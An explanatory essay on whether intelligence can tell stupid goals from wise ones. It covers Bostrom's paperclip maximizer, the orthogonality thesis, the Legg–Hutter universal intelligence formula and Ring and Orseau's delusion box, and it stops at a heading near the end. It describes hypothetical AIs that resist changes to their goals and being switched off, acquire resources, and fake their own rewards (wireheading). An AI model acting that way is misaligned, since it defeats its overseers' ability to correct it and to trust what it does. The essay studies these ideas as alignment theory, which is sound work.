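# Whether a Definition of Intelligence Can Tell Stupid Goals from Wise Ones, and How Facts Bear on Values

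## The question and the terms it needs

The paperclip maximizer is an imagined artificial intelligence (AI) whose only aim is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) supposed that a well-meaning team of programmers might build one by mistake. It would turn the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories, and it would resist any attempt to change its aim. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) listed it alongside two similar machines. One aims only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and the other aims only to calculate decimal places of pi for ever.

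Many people who meet these examples think such a mind would be stupid. They think that even if it could outwit every human opponent and invent technologies nobody has imagined, it would have missed something a child can see, which is that paperclips aren't worth that much. Some specialists talk this way too. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's later book of the same name, calls tiling the universe with paperclips a foolish goal.

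LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer*, an entry in the wiki of an online forum where people discuss AI risk, gives the standard reply. It grants that the behaviour can look like "super-stupidity". For a human it would be, because a human would be sacrificing life, love and variety, all of which humans care about. The machine cares about none of them, so it sacrifices nothing that it values. This is correct, but it shows only that the machine does well as judged by its own values. People who call it stupid usually mean that there is something wrong with those values.

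Calling the machine stupid for misunderstanding its instructions is a separate complaint, and the example doesn't depend on any misunderstanding. The makers surely wanted a sensible supply of paperclips, but the machine may know this, as it knows other facts about the world, and have no interest in acting on it. The preferred version on the forum's wiki now has the machine making molecular squiggles shaped like paperclips, which are too small to be of any use. In that version the makers never asked for anything of the sort, and the goal emerged inside the machine by accident.

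Experiments suggest that the reaction is part of a wider habit of inferring morality from intelligence. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine studies with 3,895 participants. In one, 353 people in the UK read about a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, and the researchers asked them to take "intelligence" to mean only the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent had. The participants still expected the more intelligent agent to know more about morality and to care more about helping others, avoiding harm and being fair. The effect on caring was smaller. After allowing for the other factors, the agent's intelligence level accounted for about 16% of the variance in those ratings, compared with 50% for moral knowledge and skill. In a follow-up with 362 people, a sudden boost to the agent's intelligence raised ratings of its moral motivation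 about twice as much for the AI as for the man, in standardized terms.

The inference also ran the other way, from morality to intelligence. In a study of 695 people, Myers and Everett found that participants rated agents with low morality as less intelligent, and the immoral human fared worst. None of this research tested goals like making paperclips, and the samples were British. It does show that an agent's values affect how intelligent people think it is, and that an explicit definition of intelligence doesn't stop people from inferring an agent's values from its intelligence. Whether they are right to make these inferences is a separate question, and discussing it requires some terms.

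### Agents, goals and utilities

An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Exactly what it takes to have a goal is open to dispute, but a rough account is enough here. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) describes a system's goals as the things that motivate its behaviour, or the states it wants to achieve.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to achieve another goal. An office manager who orders paperclips has an instrumental goal, since she wants them to hold papers together and would accept staples instead. For the paperclip maximizer, making paperclips is the final goal, and acquiring steel, electricity and factories is instrumental. Its own survival may be instrumental too. Bostrom points out that humans often place some final value on staying alive, while an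 artificial agent might place none on it and still protect itself, because it can't make paperclips once it is switched off.

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that preferred outcomes have higher numbers. It lets an agent choose when it isn't sure what will happen. The agent takes each possible outcome of an action, multiplies its utility by its probability and adds up the results:

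EU(action) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …

The sum is the action's expected utility. An expected-utility maximizer takes the action with the highest one.

Suppose the maximizer's utility is the number of paperclips. It can keep its old factory, which will certainly produce 1,000 clips, or rebuild it, which has a 60% chance of yielding 2,000 clips and a 40% chance of yielding only 100. Keeping the factory has an expected utility of 1,000, and rebuilding has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2,000 + 0.4 × 100 = 1,240, so the agent rebuilds. Now suppose that rebuilding is sure to injure 50 workers, and that the agent has a different utility function, which subtracts 10 for each injury. Rebuilding now comes to 1,240 − 500 = 740, so the agent keeps the old factory. It reasoned correctly both times, using the same probabilities and arithmetic, and only the utilities changed. An agent can be better or worse at estimating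 probabilities and thinking of options, but nothing in the calculation tests whether its utilities are sensible.

This can produce behaviour that looks mad from outside. Bostrom considers an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it might count them again, because there is always a small chance of error. If one more check raises its confidence from 99.9% to 99.99%, and it has no better use for its resources, then checking has the higher expected utility. So it checks again, and it may go on acquiring resources to keep checking.

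In his 2003 paper, Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Deep Blue, the chess computer, doesn't qualify because it is good at only one thing. The scientific community doesn't qualify either. It achieves things no individual could, but it isn't integrated enough to count as a single intellect, since nobody can have a conversation with it.

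A descriptive claim is about how things are, while a normative claim is about how they ought to be, or about what there is reason to do or believe. "This machine will turn the oceans into paperclips" is descriptive, and so is "this machine wants paperclips more than anything else", even though it mentions a want. "Nobody should want paperclips more than anything else" is normative. Calling somebody stupid can mean that they reason badly, and it usually also expresses a low opinion of them. Philosophers call concepts that mix description and evaluation "thick", and Myers and Everett count both intelligence and morality among them. That may be one reason why arguments about the paperclip maximizer so often go unresolved, since one side uses "intelligent" as a measure of ability and the other takes it as praise.

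### Intelligence, rationality and wisdom

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to mean more than that. His example is a man whom the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). This man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit argued that such a preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and asks readers to grant only that it needn't be unintelligent, since the man could plan flawlessly around it. Rationality in the fuller sense, which judges final goals as well as the means to them, is called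 substantive rationality. Wisdom also covers goals, since it is good judgement about what to pursue as well as how. Bostrom describes it in *Superintelligence* (2014) as "the ability to get the important things approximately right", a line reproduced in organism.earth's *Nick Bostrom*.

That description leaves open whose idea of importance counts. If importance depends on what the agent cares about, a competent paperclip maximizer might be very wise. If some things are important regardless of what an agent cares about, the maximizer is foolish, but this view needs an explanation of what makes those things important.

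Bostrom's usage changed on this point, or at least became more careful. His 2003 definition of superintelligence includes "general wisdom" among the fields in which such a mind outdoes humans, yet a few paragraphs later he says it is perfectly possible for a superintelligence to want nothing except paperclips. Both statements can be true only if "general wisdom" means something less than good judgement about final goals, perhaps foresight or skill at giving practical advice. By 2012 Bostrom explicitly separates intelligence from wise final goals, warning against assuming that a superintelligence will share the final values people associate with wisdom, such as benevolence, humility and scientific curiosity.

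*General purpose intelligence*, an essay defending Bostrom's position, says that the word "intelligence" has too many connotations and that "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality" would be better. The essay keeps "intelligence" only because the word is so well established. An "efficient" paperclip maximizer would probably provoke fewer objections, since people don't expect efficiency to guarantee good goals.

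### Two questions

The subject divides into a question about definitions and a question about facts.

The question about definitions is whether anyone could define intelligence, or something close to it, so that a worthless final goal counts against the agent however skilfully it pursues that goal. Anyone can add a clause that rules out devotion to paperclips, but it is harder to find a standard that explains what is wrong with paperclips and sand-counting instead of just listing goals that whoever wrote it dislikes. Calculating digits of pi is an awkward case for any such standard. People who do it as a hobby don't seem stupid, so the fault may lie less in the goal than in having no other goals.

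The question about facts is whether knowing them could provide a standard for telling stupid goals from wise ones. Everyone agrees that a very intelligent agent would be very good at learning facts about the world. If knowing enough of them could show that paperclips aren't worth pursuing, a paperclip maximizer would have all it needed to see the fault in its goal, and even a purely instrumental notion of intelligence would have some bearing on goals. The obvious obstacle is the is–ought gap, the claim that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from purely descriptive premises.

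The two questions can have different answers. A philosopher might think that some goals are objectively worthless and that an agent could be superb at prediction and planning without noticing this. Bostrom allows for this view. He argues that even if there are objective moral facts, and even if anyone who fully grasped them would have to be moved by them, grasping them might take some faculty that a brilliant planner could lack. A philosopher who holds this view could call the paperclip maximizer irrational or unwise and still agree with Bostrom about everything it would do.

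### Why the answer matters

If enough ability guaranteed good goals, the builders of a very able AI wouldn't need to make a separate effort to give it good ones, and, as Dung says, there would be no need to worry about harm from a superintelligence. (He adds in a footnote that it might still wipe out humanity if that were the morally right thing to do, in which case people probably ought not to resist.) But if the orthogonality thesis is true, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so the builders have to make sure the goals are good. Bostrom thinks it matters enormously that they get this right at the start, because an agent that cares about a goal will normally try to keep it. A paperclip maximizer would therefore normally resist becoming friendly, just as a friendly machine would resist becoming hostile.

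There is some reason to hope that ability brings goodness with it. In a summary of his paper, Dung explains that the two seem connected because a smarter person should, other things being equal, be better at reasoning and learning, including about morality. He mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany.

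It is unclear how far Aaronson's example generalizes. The scientists in it were all human, and their upbringings and feelings may explain the pattern better than their intelligence does. Bostrom asks readers to picture the space of all possible minds, in which the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill would be close neighbours, however different they seem to other people. A pattern that holds among humans might not hold for a machine far from them in that space.

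Existing AI systems don't settle the matter either. Myers and Everett cite growing evidence that more capable current systems also agree better with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to deliberate and expensive safety training, and say that a capable model without that training doesn't show the same agreement. If they are right about the cause, someone who trusts a system because it is clever may be right to trust it today, but for a bad reason. They worry that people who reason this way will stop asking for the safety training, and that the agreement will then disappear.

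## Intelligence defined as the ability to achieve goals

Bostrom informally describes intelligence as skill at finding means to given ends. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned a very similar notion into a formula. A reader can check the formula to see exactly where goals come in and whether any part of it could count against a bad goal.

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered 70-odd definitions from psychologists, AI researchers and others. In *Universal Intelligence*, published later that year, they quoted ten that seemed to them to share an outlook, and looked for what the ten had in common. All of them concern an individual dealing with an environment. The individual can succeed or fail, so there must be a goal, though the definitions don't specify it. Because they stress learning and adapting, the environment must not be fully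 predictable. Legg and Hutter combined these features into their own definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

Some of the ten were already openly neutral about goals. The psychologist Robert Sternberg defined intelligence as skill in achieving whatever a person wants to attain, and gave as examples getting good grades and becoming a basketball player or an actress. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905, put judgement, "otherwise called good sense", at the centre of intelligence. He explained good sense as practical sense, initiative and the ability to adapt to circumstances. A paperclip maximizer could have plenty of all three, so Binet's definition gives little support to people who think it lacks good sense.

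### The formula

In the formal version, the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which somebody tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up. A correct guess wins both coins. The best strategy with fair coins is to guess one head every time, but if the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

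Rewards give the agent a way to learn its goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would require language, which dogs and many machines lack. So the environment uses rewards as an animal trainer uses treats. In a narrow sense the agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but in a broader sense it is whatever the environment rewards.

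The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence. π represents the agent by its policy, a rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. μ is one environment, and Σ means adding up over every environment that a computer program could simulate, including those that involve chance, provided that the environment's total reward never exceeds 1.

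V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. The total is capped at 1, so V(π, μ) lies between 0 and 1. The cap also means that Legg and Hutter don't have to specify how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones, because each environment determines this by how it distributes rewards over time.

K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it by repeating one step, while a long random string has high complexity because a program usually has to write it out in full. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so more complex environments count for less.

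Some such weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and they can't all count equally in a finite total. Legg and Hutter chose this one to encourage Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. An intelligence test may ask what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. (This preference for simplicity is itself a norm about what to believe.)

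As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose that there are only two environments and two agents.

| Environment | K | Weight | Agent A's expected reward | Agent B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Complex | 5 | 1/32 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Agent A scores 0.9/4 + 0.1/32, or about 0.228, and Agent B scores 0.6/4 + 1.0/32, or about 0.181. A scores higher even though B is perfect at the complex task and A is almost useless at it, because that task has a weight of only 1/32. A would still score higher if it got zero on the complex task. A plain average would put B well ahead, with 0.8 against 0.5.

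The measure ranks simple agents roughly as expected. Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess alone carries little weight. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward does better, since almost every environment has regularities it can exploit. AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest score. It considers every environment consistent with its observations so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run AIXI, because no program can compute K in general. The exact value of Υ cannot be computed for the same reason, so Legg and Hutter present it as a definition of intelligence and leave practical tests for later.

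### Where goals come in

The rewards in V(π, μ) come from the environment μ, so the formula measures the agent against a goal that the environment supplies. The agent may have goals of its own, but the formula has no term for them.

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence doesn't require the assigned goal to be worth achieving. One of their own examples is an environment that rewards the agent for alternating between two actions, "up" and "down". This seems pointless, yet an agent that doesn't do it scores lower, and the environment has a lot of weight in the overall score because its program is so short. An environment that rewarded correct digits of pi would also have a short program. One that rewarded running a good hospital would need a program that specified patients, diseases and what counts as good care, so its weight would be tiny.

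K measures the complexity of the whole environment, not just of the goal, so making paperclips in a realistic world would also have a minute weight. But if two environments differ only in what they reward, the one whose goal is shorter to specify will generally get more weight, and "as many paperclips as possible" is much shorter than any serious account of people living well. If anything, then, the measure favours trivial goals. This is a side effect of Occam's razor, which is a reason to try simple guesses first when working out what an environment will reward, but not a reason to think that simple goals are more worth achieving.

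Suppose a paperclip maximizer takes the test. If it ignores the rewards, it has no reason to alternate between "up" and "down", because doing so makes no paperclips. It will probably do about as well as an agent that acts at random, which Legg and Hutter put at the bottom of the scale, at least among agents that aren't trying to do badly. The low score would have nothing to do with what is wrong with paperclips as a goal, though it might seem to support people who call the machine stupid. A doctor who ignored the rewards because she was worried about her patients would score just as badly.

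Suppose instead that the testers have promised a steel mill to whichever agent gets the highest score. The machine now wants rewards as a means to paperclips, so it plays every game as well as it can. It has the same policy, and therefore the same score, as an equally able agent that wants rewards for their own sake. Legg and Hutter accept this sort of consequence, and have told critics that they don't care what goes on inside an agent so long as it performs well. So the same machine, with its skill and final goal unchanged, could score near the bottom or near the top, depending on whether it thought rewards would be useful.

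*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that the bottom of the scale is also odd because getting the lowest possible score is as hard as getting the highest. If every reward r is replaced with 1 − r, AIXI becomes an agent that avoids reward with perfect skill. It gets the lowest score, though nothing is wrong with its predictions or planning. So an agent's goal can lower its score after all, but only by conflicting with the rewards, whatever they are given for.

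### Choosing a reference machine

The length of the shortest program, K, depends on the computer that runs it, so mathematicians define K relative to a reference machine, an idealized general-purpose computer. Switching to another machine changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, because one machine can simulate the other with a program of fixed length. That limit is enough for many purposes, but here K is an exponent, so a difference of ten bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a change of machine could alter the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, so long as the machine was simple.

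Leike and Hutter later showed that the choice of reference machine can bring AIXI's score close to zero. They design an environment around the first action AIXI chooses. An agent that takes that action never receives any reward, and an agent that takes any other action receives the full reward. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99% of the weight. AIXI now scores at most 0.01, while any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.99.

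Leike and Hutter also kept the test the same and changed the machine on which AIXI bases its expectations. AIXI then starts out almost certain that any departure from some routine will bring it zero reward forever. While it keeps to the routine, it sees exactly what it would see if there were no such danger, so no evidence ever weakens the belief. It will leave the routine only if it expects almost no reward from continuing. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. If the routine is bad enough, the prior can bring AIXI's score as close to the minimum as they like, a result they headed "Some AIXIs are Stupid". By a similar construction, any computable policy, even one of doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

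Both constructions rely on contrived machines, which Leike and Hutter say should count as unnatural. But nobody has a satisfactory account of which machines are natural. Markus Müller tried to base one on how easily each machine can imitate the others, but the stationary distribution he needed doesn't exist. Requiring a short translation to and from some standard machine only moves the problem to the choice of the standard. So the result shows that the formula can't settle the ranking until somebody has chosen a machine, not that sensible people would disagree wildly about which agents are intelligent.

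The dogmatic AIXI has a defect that can fairly be called stupid. It has the ordinary goal of collecting reward and plans perfectly, but it starts with a ridiculous belief that it can never unlearn. A paperclip maximizer need not have any such belief.

Somebody's judgement about which tasks matter could also enter through the choice of machine. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) estimates an agent's score by running it on randomly generated programs in a language with eight basic symbols. According to the paper, a machine built around lists would favour environments that are easy to describe with lists, and one built around logical rules would favour environments made of rules. One could also choose a machine that resembles the real world, so that each challenge counts roughly in proportion to the chance of meeting it. In principle, somebody could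 choose a machine on which worthwhile tasks have short programs. But the standard of worth would then come from that person, and the score would still depend only on how well the agent did at the tasks it was set.

Another complaint is that simple environments dominate an agent's score on any ordinary machine. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, observes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, and says that the score depends almost entirely on the others. An environment with a complexity of 101 has a weight of about 4 × 10^(−31). Together, the infinitely many environments above 100 still have some weight, and how much depends on the machine. But no single one of them affects the score noticeably, and presumably every environment as complicated as a hospital is among them.

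Alexander's alternative is to treat environments as voters, each of which votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it. This removes the weights, but one must still choose how to count infinitely many votes, and different methods can give opposite results. He also notes that if environments can punish as well as reward, the ranking ought to depend on attitudes to risk. An agent that always plays on may win more than one that stops as soon as it has earned a reward of 1, or it may lose everything, so which is more intelligent seems to depend on how much one minds losing.

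Pluralists about intelligence would reject the idea of a single total. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) notes that the formula assumes all environments can be placed on one scale, which pluralists deny. Their example is the desert ant, which finds its way home by keeping track of the distance and direction it has travelled. This works very well in a featureless desert but would be disastrous in a forest. Realists answer that ants and humans are solving the same abstract problem in different ways, and pluralists reply that the shared problem exists only in the mind of the person analysing them. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that if pluralists count every strategy that works in its niche as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes much.

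### The delusion box

So far the agent has had to earn its rewards. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau considered what would happen if it could fake them. They imagined a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent's senses. On every turn, the agent sends an action to the environment and a program to the box. The box runs the program on the incoming observation and passes the result to the agent. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged.

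Ring and Orseau considered four agents that have access to the box and plan in the same way, differing only in their utility functions and in how they weigh the future. The reward-seeking agent programs the box to show it a reward of 1 on every turn. The goal-seeking agent judges from its observations whether its goal has been met, so it feeds itself the shortest series of observations that meets the goal. The prediction-seeking agent gains utility by predicting its inputs correctly, so it makes them easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids relying on the box. Its utility comes from observations that rule out as many hypotheses about the world as possible, and input it wrote itself would hide the world from it.

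A short calculation shows when the reward seeker gives in. Let P be the probability it assigns to there being a working box, and let r be the average reward it would get honestly if there is one. Using the box is worth at least P × 1. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, where the last term generously assumes full reward if there turns out to be no box. Using the box is therefore certain to be better once

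P > 1/(2 − r)

If honest work yields 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is about 67% sure the box exists. If honest work yields 0.9, the figure rises to about 91%. These are upper limits, so the agent may well start sooner.

Many people would call this behaviour stupid too. Ring and Orseau compare it to taking drugs, but point out that the reward seeker, unlike a human addict, can still reason and receive information about the world. The reward seeker could also do harm. When they allowed the environment to alter the agent's code, they argued that, in a simplified case, the best reward-seeking strategy was identical to that of an agent whose only goal was to survive, because the reward seeker has to protect the code that keeps the box giving it reward.

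Universal intelligence gives no grounds for calling any of this a failure. V(π, μ) adds up the rewards that reach the agent, and the box is part of the environment in this set-up, so a forged reward counts as much as an earned one. Legg and Hutter foresaw the difficulty. They wrote that the framework would become meaningless if an agent had complete control over its rewards, and they too mentioned drugs. They thought a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interpreted the state of the environment and assigned rewards accordingly, but for simplicity they had the environment supply the rewards.

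Calling the behaviour a failure requires an outside standard. Ring and Orseau use that of the designers, who built the agent to perform some task that it probably won't complete. They write that from the agent's own perspective, "it is just doing its job".

The same thing could happen to a paperclip maximizer, depending on how its makers wrote its utility function. If its utility is the number of paperclips it observes, then it should show itself endless paperclips and never make one. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends making utility depend on the agent's model of the environment instead of its raw inputs. Such an agent would work out that faking its observations adds no paperclips to the world, so it would have no reason to use the box. The model has to be accurate, because an agent with a wrong one can come to harm, like the person in the paper's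 example who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

With that change, self-deception counts as failure under the formalism, because an agent that fools itself about paperclips doesn't achieve its own goal. But the agent that avoids this failure is the one from Bostrom's example, which makes real paperclips. It is more in touch with reality than the agent with the box, but it does more harm.

### Intelligence and power

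A blunter objection is that "the ability to achieve goals" describes power. By this definition, the most intelligent people should be those who can get the most done, and dictators are obvious candidates. Stalin industrialized a huge country, destroyed his rivals and dominated half of Europe, while Richard Trevithick, a pioneer of the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty. Yet few people would conclude that Stalin was much more intelligent than Trevithick, let alone the most intelligent person who ever lived.

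The usual reply distinguishes ability from resources. Stalin's army and police obeyed him largely because of the office he held, and somebody else in that office could have given them orders too. A fair comparison would put different people in the same position and see how each did. The formula does this by comparing agents' values of V(π, μ) within the same environment μ. An army is part of μ, so every agent in that environment can use it, and the total also covers countless environments where no agent has an army.

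The definition also allows for luck. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. Anyone who answers "Yes" gets the note, so a sensible player soon says "Yes" every time. But the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says "Yes" to the thirteenth note. A very dim player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say "No" to that note and survive. Legg and Hutter say "Yes" is still the intelligent choice, given what the player knows, because intelligence means doing what one would expect to succeed. One success, or even a career of them, is therefore weak evidence of intelligence.

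This answers the objection in principle, but in practice it is hard to separate skill from circumstances. Winning people's loyalty takes skill, which should count, but having the right face, family and enemies also helps. Nobody can rerun Soviet history with Trevithick in charge to see how much the circumstances mattered.

A machine's intelligence is harder to separate from its resources than a person's. Some definitions, such as Ray Kurzweil's, make intelligence a matter of using limited resources well. Legg and Hutter don't include efficiency in theirs. They argue that if a rat had human-level abilities, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. Their definition allows an agent to have an enormous brain, or even an absurdly large table of stored answers, as long as it performs well. So computing power inside the agent adds to its ability, but an army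 outside it doesn't. For people, the skull is a good enough boundary. But if a paperclip maximizer buys a second data centre and runs itself on both, whether it has become more intelligent or only gained resources depends on whether the new data centre counts as part of the agent.

Even after allowing fully for resources and luck, some people will still refuse to rank Stalin highly for intelligence, perhaps because of what he did with his abilities. Myers and Everett's participants, who rated immoral people as less intelligent, seem to have reacted this way. Separating ability from resources doesn't answer this objection, because the measure still ignores his goals.

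## Can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

Legg and Hutter's formula leaves out an agent's own goals, but that doesn't prove that a very able agent could have any goal. Enough ability might still bring certain goals with it, just as iron always glows once it is hot enough, even though a thermometer doesn't measure colour. Bostrom denies this. His orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, have more or less any final goal.

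"More or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complicated goals, because it couldn't hold them in memory. A system also needs some processing power to connect a goal to its decisions, and without that connection it hardly makes sense to say the system has the goal. And a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long. "In principle" means that the combinations are logically possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal may still be hard in practice, even for people who know how to build the rest of it.

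In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, says the thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as impressing people who want it to be much less efficient. Others are too complicated for any agent to pursue sensibly, such as a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or one where checking what the goal is takes twenty years. Armstrong excludes both kinds, but he keeps goals that are merely impossible to achieve. For example, an agent could try to disprove modus ponens, the rule for inferring B from "A" and "if A then B". It would quickly realize that it had to show classical logic to be inconsistent, and it could work on that as cleverly as on anything else.

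None of these exceptions rules out an intelligent paperclip maximizer, because the goal "as many paperclips as possible" is short and doesn't mention intelligence.

### Beliefs that motivate

An obvious objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to believe certain things, such as that suffering is bad, and these beliefs would move it to act. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom welcomes this support for his thesis but says he doesn't need it, and he gives three ways the thesis could hold even if some beliefs motivate action by themselves.

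The agent might have other desires that are strong enough to override the belief. A paperclip maximizer could be slightly inclined to spare people but far more inclined to make paperclips. Or intelligence, however high, might not lead to the motivating beliefs. Or somebody might build a system that steers the world very effectively towards some outcome but is so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire, in which case it would have no beliefs that could redirect it.

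Any one of these would be enough, so an opponent has to rule out all of them. To do that, she must hold that every sufficiently intelligent system has beliefs, that these include the motivating ones, and that the motivating beliefs outweigh everything else the system wants. A man who feels guilty about telling a lie may show that moral beliefs have some power to move people, but his didn't outweigh whatever made him lie.

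### Three claims with one name

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for several different claims, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others. The weakest claim is that an agent with nearly any combination of intelligence and goals is possible, which is all that Bostrom's wording requires.

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky adds a stronger version, which says that an odd goal adds no difficulty of its own. A mind that wants paperclips needn't be more twisted, more complicated or less efficient than any other mind, and the only difficulty it faces is that of making paperclips.

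An even stronger claim, of a different kind, is that ability and goals are statistically independent in the AIs that people will build. If that were true, knowing how able a system was would tell us nothing about its goals.

A superintelligent paperclip maximizer could be possible but harder to build than other minds, and unlikely to exist. Similarly, Georges Perec wrote a good novel without the letter "e", but leaving it out makes writing a novel much harder, and hardly any novelists try.

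The name adds to the confusion, since statisticians sometimes call uncorrelated variables orthogonal. Armstrong opens with evidence about correlation before arguing for possibility. He lists eminent scientists and inventors of every moral type, calling Darwin very humanitarian, Newton vindictive and Edison belligerent in business. He counts Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime experiments with biological weapons on prisoners, among the few who showed real evil. He suggests that intelligence and ethics vary independently, at least "to some extent". The list shows that brilliance doesn't guarantee goodness, but it can't show that the two are uncorrelated, because Armstrong chose the names to illustrate variety and didn't compare them with a sample of less gifted people. Aaronson's remark about how few great intellectuals supported Nazi Germany has much the same weakness, though it suggests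 that intelligence and goodness are correlated.

### Could such agents exist?

One argument for possibility starts from the number of minds there could be. Yudkowsky considers the 2^1,000,000 minds that a million bits could specify. A claim that some mind has a given property has that many chances to be true. He admits that this argument would work for almost any property. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a fuller copy of the same article, raises the objection that it would work equally well for minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. Some possible minds surely do believe this, but they might all be feeble or confused. So the argument may show that some possible mind wants paperclips without showing that any such mind is very intelligent.

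Armstrong first assumes unlimited computing power. If progress towards a goal can be measured, it can be rewarded, and AIXI will collect those rewards about as well as any agent could. If the rewards are tied to a different goal, AIXI pursues that goal with the same skill. Ring and Orseau's delusion box complicates this, because a reward seeker might prefer to fake the measurement, but Armstrong sets aside problems about measuring goals. He also offers another ideal agent, in which a vast computer outside the universe predicts what will happen and advises an obedient agent inside it.

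Neither agent could really exist, so the next step is to extend the argument to machines that could. Suppose that an agent like AIXI, with its impossible resources, designed a machine that could exist in our universe and accomplish the agent's goal there. It would come up with the most effective machine that physics allows. If the design works in the thought experiment, the machine is possible, even though its designer isn't.

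Anybody who denies the thesis, Armstrong says, must believe that there is some goal G that no efficient real-world algorithm could have. He spells out what else they would have to believe:

- The super-agent would fail to design such an algorithm, despite its unlimited resources.
- A human society would also fail, even if it were highly motivated and had a million years, huge resources and a great deal of knowledge about AI.
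- No pattern of training could produce such an algorithm, and neither could evolution.
- A rich and highly motivated society couldn't achieve G by its own efforts either, since the society would itself count as an algorithm with goal G.

He thinks all these claims are extraordinarily strong, and that the one about a society's own efforts goes against everything people know about human nature. In case anyone doubts that a society would be motivated to design the algorithm, he imagines a powerful being that will reward the society if it succeeds and destroy it if it fails. The being promises never to use the algorithm, so nobody needs to have moral qualms about designing it.

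This argument has a gap, because an agent can achieve G without wanting it. A super-agent that wanted paperclips might find that the best machine it could build was one that wanted money and took orders for paperclips. A society under threat of destruction would make paperclips in order to survive. Armstrong can reply that he defines goals by behaviour. In a footnote he says, informally, that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so a system that produces paperclips whatever the circumstances has paperclips as a goal. That definition is enough for anyone who wants to know what the system will do, but it won't satisfy somebody who thinks that an intelligent mind could make paperclips for a reason yet couldn't want them for their own sake.

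In discussing human-level AI, Armstrong observes that people's instrumental goals vary much more than their final goals. People will fill in forms, walk dogs or put sharks into tanks if they are paid or threatened with a gun. He suggests building a program with two parts that work like a gunman and his victim. One part does the thinking. The other checks progress towards a goal, such as making paperclips, and punishes or erases the thinking part if there isn't enough. The checking part needn't be clever. The whole program would pursue paperclips as steadily as if making them were its final goal.

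Armstrong suggests other ways to widen the range of goals an AI could have. An AI modelled on a particular person could have any goal that person has had, however bizarre. A programmer could build an "anti-agent" whose only goal is to frustrate someone else's plans, and it might carry on after that person died. Two AIs with different goals could negotiate a joint goal and run as a single program. Armstrong doesn't claim that these methods would yield every goal, but he thinks they would almost certainly yield any that a human could understand.

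### Could people build a superintelligence with any goal?

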